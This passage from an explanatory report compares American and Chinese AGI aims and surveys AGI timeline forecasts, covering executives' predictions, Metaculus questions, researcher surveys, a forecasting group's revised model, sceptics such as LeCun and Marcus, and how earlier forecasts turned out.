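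The two leaders disagreed on regulation. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had written after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, has been building a new international body. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, it is based in Shanghai, has 29 founding members and focuses on developing countries. Xi presented it as a milestone in a speech that stressed open-source AI as a public good.

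Neither the September agreement, as both sides published it, nor China's November account mentions how capable AI is now or will be soon. A government that expected AGI within a year or two might want a hotline and talks about risks, but so might one that was worried about hackers or about a chatbot misreading a ship's cargo. The summits show that both governments take AI seriously and that each regards the other as the country it most needs to talk to, but they are not evidence that either expects AGI soon.

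### Whose intentions count as a country's

The two sides of the debate about China agree on most of the facts. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. The CSET researchers who consider embodied AI a Chinese route to AGI acknowledge that it may only produce more useful robots. The two sides differ mainly on whether the ambitions of a minority of companies, scientists and cities represent China's.

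Neither the American nor the Chinese government makes AGI its main goal in its published plans, but the strongest laboratories in both countries do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that the countries want different things. The difference is sharpest when one compares the aims of American companies with those of Chinese ministries. The countries look more similar when one compares companies with companies and governments with governments, though American companies still spend much more and the Chinese government still emphasizes factories and robots more.

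Treating the countries differently is partly justified because Beijing has more control over its laboratories than Washington has over American ones. It has held back imports of Nvidia chips that some Chinese laboratories would like to use, and it was reportedly considering restrictions on exporting advanced Chinese models, although laboratory leaders told Asia Society that they had felt no pressure to stop releasing their models openly. Government priorities should therefore predict what developers do slightly better in China than in the United States. But Beijing has not stopped DeepSeek or Moonshot from training ever larger general models, which they would also do if AGI were official policy.

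A few disagreements are about facts. China could have a secret AGI programme, or its leaders' views could be changing, as Stokes suggests in the CNAS study by calling AGI a rising priority in Beijing. Evidence of a national AGI effort might include the government giving one laboratory a large share of the country's chips, or leading researchers suddenly ceasing to publish. No such evidence is public, and China's scarce chips remain divided among many competing companies.

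Whether China is approaching AGI depends more on its laboratories' work than on the government's stated goal. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, would be just as capable if no official had ever mentioned AGI.

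## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Recent forecasts put AGI anywhere from next year to the second half of the century. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from forecasters answering different questions.

### The latest dates

Leaders of American laboratories give some of the earliest dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and Kanchwala notes that he used to give a wider range of dates. In November Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", which only has to match what most people can do, would arrive before 2028, the news site Digg reported. The two forecasts are compatible because Legg's target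 is easier. Elon Musk forecasts AGI for the end of 2026, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The same scorecard lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate as about a decade.

Chinese laboratory leaders tend to give vaguer forecasts. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI a certainty but gave no year.

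Among outside forecasters, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI would probably replace human AI researchers during 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that it could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Expert panels and surveys give much later dates. The main ones are the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), and the survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Forecasts on the website Metaculus fall in between.

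| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all white-collar tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a robotic one | Median November 2030 |
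| Superforecasters on the panel | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| Experts on the panel | April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can fully take over every occupation | Median 2116 |

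The panel's forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and half of that by 2050, thinks there is only a 40% chance by 2050. The panel also sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

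### How Metaculus words and resolves its question

Matthew Barnett wrote the Metaculus question in August 2020 (Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*). It asks when someone will announce a single system that can do four things:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to catch it out can send text, images and audio.
2. Assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, using a robot body.
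3. Score at least 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS on the first try.

Each forecaster enters a probability distribution over dates, and Metaculus combines these forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. Once a system meets all four conditions, a moderator resolves the question to that date, and forecasters who considered that date likely score best. The question is scheduled to stay open until December 2199.

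Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, that forecasting platforms need narrow targets they can verify, which probably makes their dates too early for broader ideas of AGI. Longterm Wiki points out that a system that passed all four tests might still be unable to work independently enough to replace an employee. The robotic test makes the dates later, because the question would stay open if a model could prove famous theorems but not assemble the car.

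Metaculus has a second question about "weakly general" AI, which does not require a robot. The medians on both questions have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | | 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

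The 2023 figure comes from Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), and the February 2026 figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The other figures come from saved copies of the two Metaculus questions, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

The expected date for the weaker question moved 20 months later over roughly three years. The question's wording may account for some of that delay. One condition is passing a Turing test of the kind that would have won a particular prize, and the competition for that prize no longer takes place. Models could have the required abilities for years before anyone ran a suitable test.

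The range matters more than the median. On the general question, the middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036. A copy of the question on the play-money market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gave an expected year of about 2036 in April 2026, compared with a Metaculus median of 2033 in February. The two forecasts may be consistent, because Manifold reports a mean, and a small chance of a very late arrival makes the mean later than the median.

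### How a survey of researchers works

Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 answered. Each person received a random selection of the questions. Half gave the probability that a milestone would come within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the years by which they would put its probability at 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each person supplied three points, through which Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$, the probability that person $i$ assigns to the milestone by year $t$. They then averaged the curves:

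$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The survey's headline year is the one in which the average forecast, $F(t)$, reaches 50%. Averaging gives confident people a lot of influence. If three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses the median instead and merges the questions about tasks and occupations. With these changes, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

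The answers to those two questions show how much wording matters. Grace and colleagues asked some people when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. But the median forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, but suggest that people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have imagined when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would exist.

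The answer format also affected the forecasts. For the same task question, people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a median of 34 years, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities implied 17. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two.

The survey also includes one of the few comparisons relevant to China. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. Many of them probably work in American laboratories now, so the difference reflects where people grew up more than the state of AI in either country.

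Comparisons over time are more reliable than any single date, as long as the question's wording stays the same. The median for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Respondents to an older poll by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Sarma and colleagues mention a suspicion, based on limited data, that forecasters always put AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 median, 24 years away, fits that pattern, but the forecasts of Hassabis and of Lifland and colleagues do not.

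### A forecast that changed in three months

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote in August that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Their preferred method starts from the speed-up $u$ that AI gives to software engineers at the leading laboratories, and assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

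$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/d}$$

If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI today, and the gain over their normal speed, $u$, doubles every six months (the doubling time $d$), they will work five times as fast in 18 months. The forecast date is when $u$ is high enough that a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI.

In the autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all of them expected one in 2027, unless developers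 deliberately slowed down.

They were right to revise their forecast after seeing surprising evidence, but the new forecast depends heavily on that one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Their simpler extrapolations run from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecast is also about AI research, which is done on computers and has results that are relatively easy to measure. AI could greatly speed up its own development and still fail for a while at other things AGI requires.

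### What the sceptics say

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, thinks that no amount of text will produce human-level AI. In November 2026 he made the case with a calculation, which IT之家 reports. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or up to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second:

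$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^6) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

A small child has already seen about 115 terabytes of data, more than the largest models have read. LeCun concludes that AI has to learn from the real world, and his company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" to do that. He considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

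The comparison counts bytes rather than useful information, and most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still have general intelligence, although they learn from touch and movement. The leading models also train on images and on the results of their own actions, so an argument against training on text alone does not show that they cannot reach general intelligence.

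Gary Marcus's main objection is that language models fail unpredictably because they imitate patterns without a stable understanding of the world. Zhu Song-Chun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, makes a related argument. In a 2017 essay, he contrasted a parrot, which needs many repetitions to copy speech it doesn't understand, with a crow that works out how to use passing cars to crack nuts. He thinks AGI requires the crow's kind of intelligence, which learns a lot from very little data.

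Some of the sceptics' specific predictions have failed badly:

- In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text would teach a machine that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.
- In 2023 he argued that language models' errors must accumulate. If each token has a probability $e$ of going wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$, which soon approaches zero. Models now complete tasks that take many thousands of tokens, because they can notice and repair mistakes, which the formula does not allow for.
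- Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". In 2025 he called Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A little over a year later, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Although the sceptics were poor at predicting what language models would learn to do next, their broader claims about what would remain difficult have held up fairly well. Models still make visual mistakes that few people would make, and robots handle objects slowly and unreliably, as LeCun's view predicts. Marcus was right that GPT-5 would not be AGI. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage three of his five tasks by the end of 2029. One of the tasks, converting written proofs into a form that a computer can check, is now close to routine,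 but cooking in a stranger's kitchen is not, so Marcus could still be right.

### How past forecasts turned out

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

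Todd scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting political events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In spring 2026, the expert panel forecast that by the end of the year models would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far.

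This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of late AGI that assume slow benchmark progress, but a weaker reason to expect AGI early. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. Many in the second group foresaw the same scores but considered them weaker evidence that human-level AI was close. Accurate benchmark forecasts can therefore show who understands the pace of progress, but not who is right about how far away AGI is.

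Famous people's predictions look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of them by September 2026 and counted one as a success, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that it would write 90% of code by then. Todd is less critical of company leaders, and thinks that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. The two assessments differ mostly because the Ledger selects the most attention-grabbing claims and counts those that come true late as failures.

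### Incentives and inside knowledge

Executives who need investors have an incentive to say that AGI is close. The usual reply is that they see systems months before anyone else does. OpenAI's staff knew what their internal model could do in mathematics before the public did. Todd's results suggest that this knowledge helps them forecast about a year ahead. It helps much less with forecasts three years ahead, because nobody has yet built the systems of 2029.

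Sceptics have financial interests too. LeCun warned in June 2026 of a "big bubble explosion" while raising $1 billion for his own approach, according to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. But he also gave a reason to doubt the cynical view that his rivals warn of extinction as marketing. Telling people that AI might kill them is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He is probably right about extinction warnings, but a forecast that AGI will arrive in two years, without such a warning, is much better marketing.

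Independent forecasts are not fully independent of AI companies or of one another. Lifland and colleagues relied on METR's estimate for Anthropic, Anthropic's own chart of how much of its research AI carries out, and staff reports of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the staff reports may be too optimistic. On prediction markets, people with stakes in AI companies can profit from moving the price, and Sarma and colleagues warn that this is easiest on distant questions with few traders. The shift towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and models is also weaker evidence than Sarma and colleagues suggest. They give it more weight because the methods are independent, but the people behind those methods read the same news and one another's forecasts.

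### Forecasts of the gap and of who gets there first

Forecasters may also have misjudged the gap between the two countries. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Gordon does not name the analysts, and whether they were wrong depends on what "as powerful" means. K3 beat Fable 5 at front-end code but trailed it overall, by Moonshot's own account. The forecast of early 2027 may still prove about right for overall ability.

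The opposite mistake was to expect China to take the lead. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* tracks a 2025 prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The Chinese model K3 ranked first in front-end code, but a win on a narrow task does not count. K3 reached third on the Artificial Analysis index, and by December the best Chinese model was 18 points behind.

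Some Chinese developers had been more cautious. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, Bloomberg reported. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap might be widening. Their caution is more credible because both had reasons to promote Chinese AI, but neither gave a method.

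Forecasts of which country will reach AGI first are rare. Metaculus has a question about who will develop it, with 98 forecasters, but publishes no odds by country. Its users give an 87% chance that the research group will belong to a for-profit company and an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project, either of which could be American or Chinese. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, an American company gets there first, with a Chinese rival close behind after stealing its model. The scenario includes detailed estimates of each side's computing power, but it describes one possible outcome without estimating how likely it is.

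Without a proper forecast of which country will reach AGI first, the best guide is the past gap between their models. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one at every point since 2023, usually by several months. If AGI comes from improving current methods, an American company will probably reach it first. China would have a better chance if AGI required a new idea, because the first laboratory to find it might not be the one with the highest scores today.
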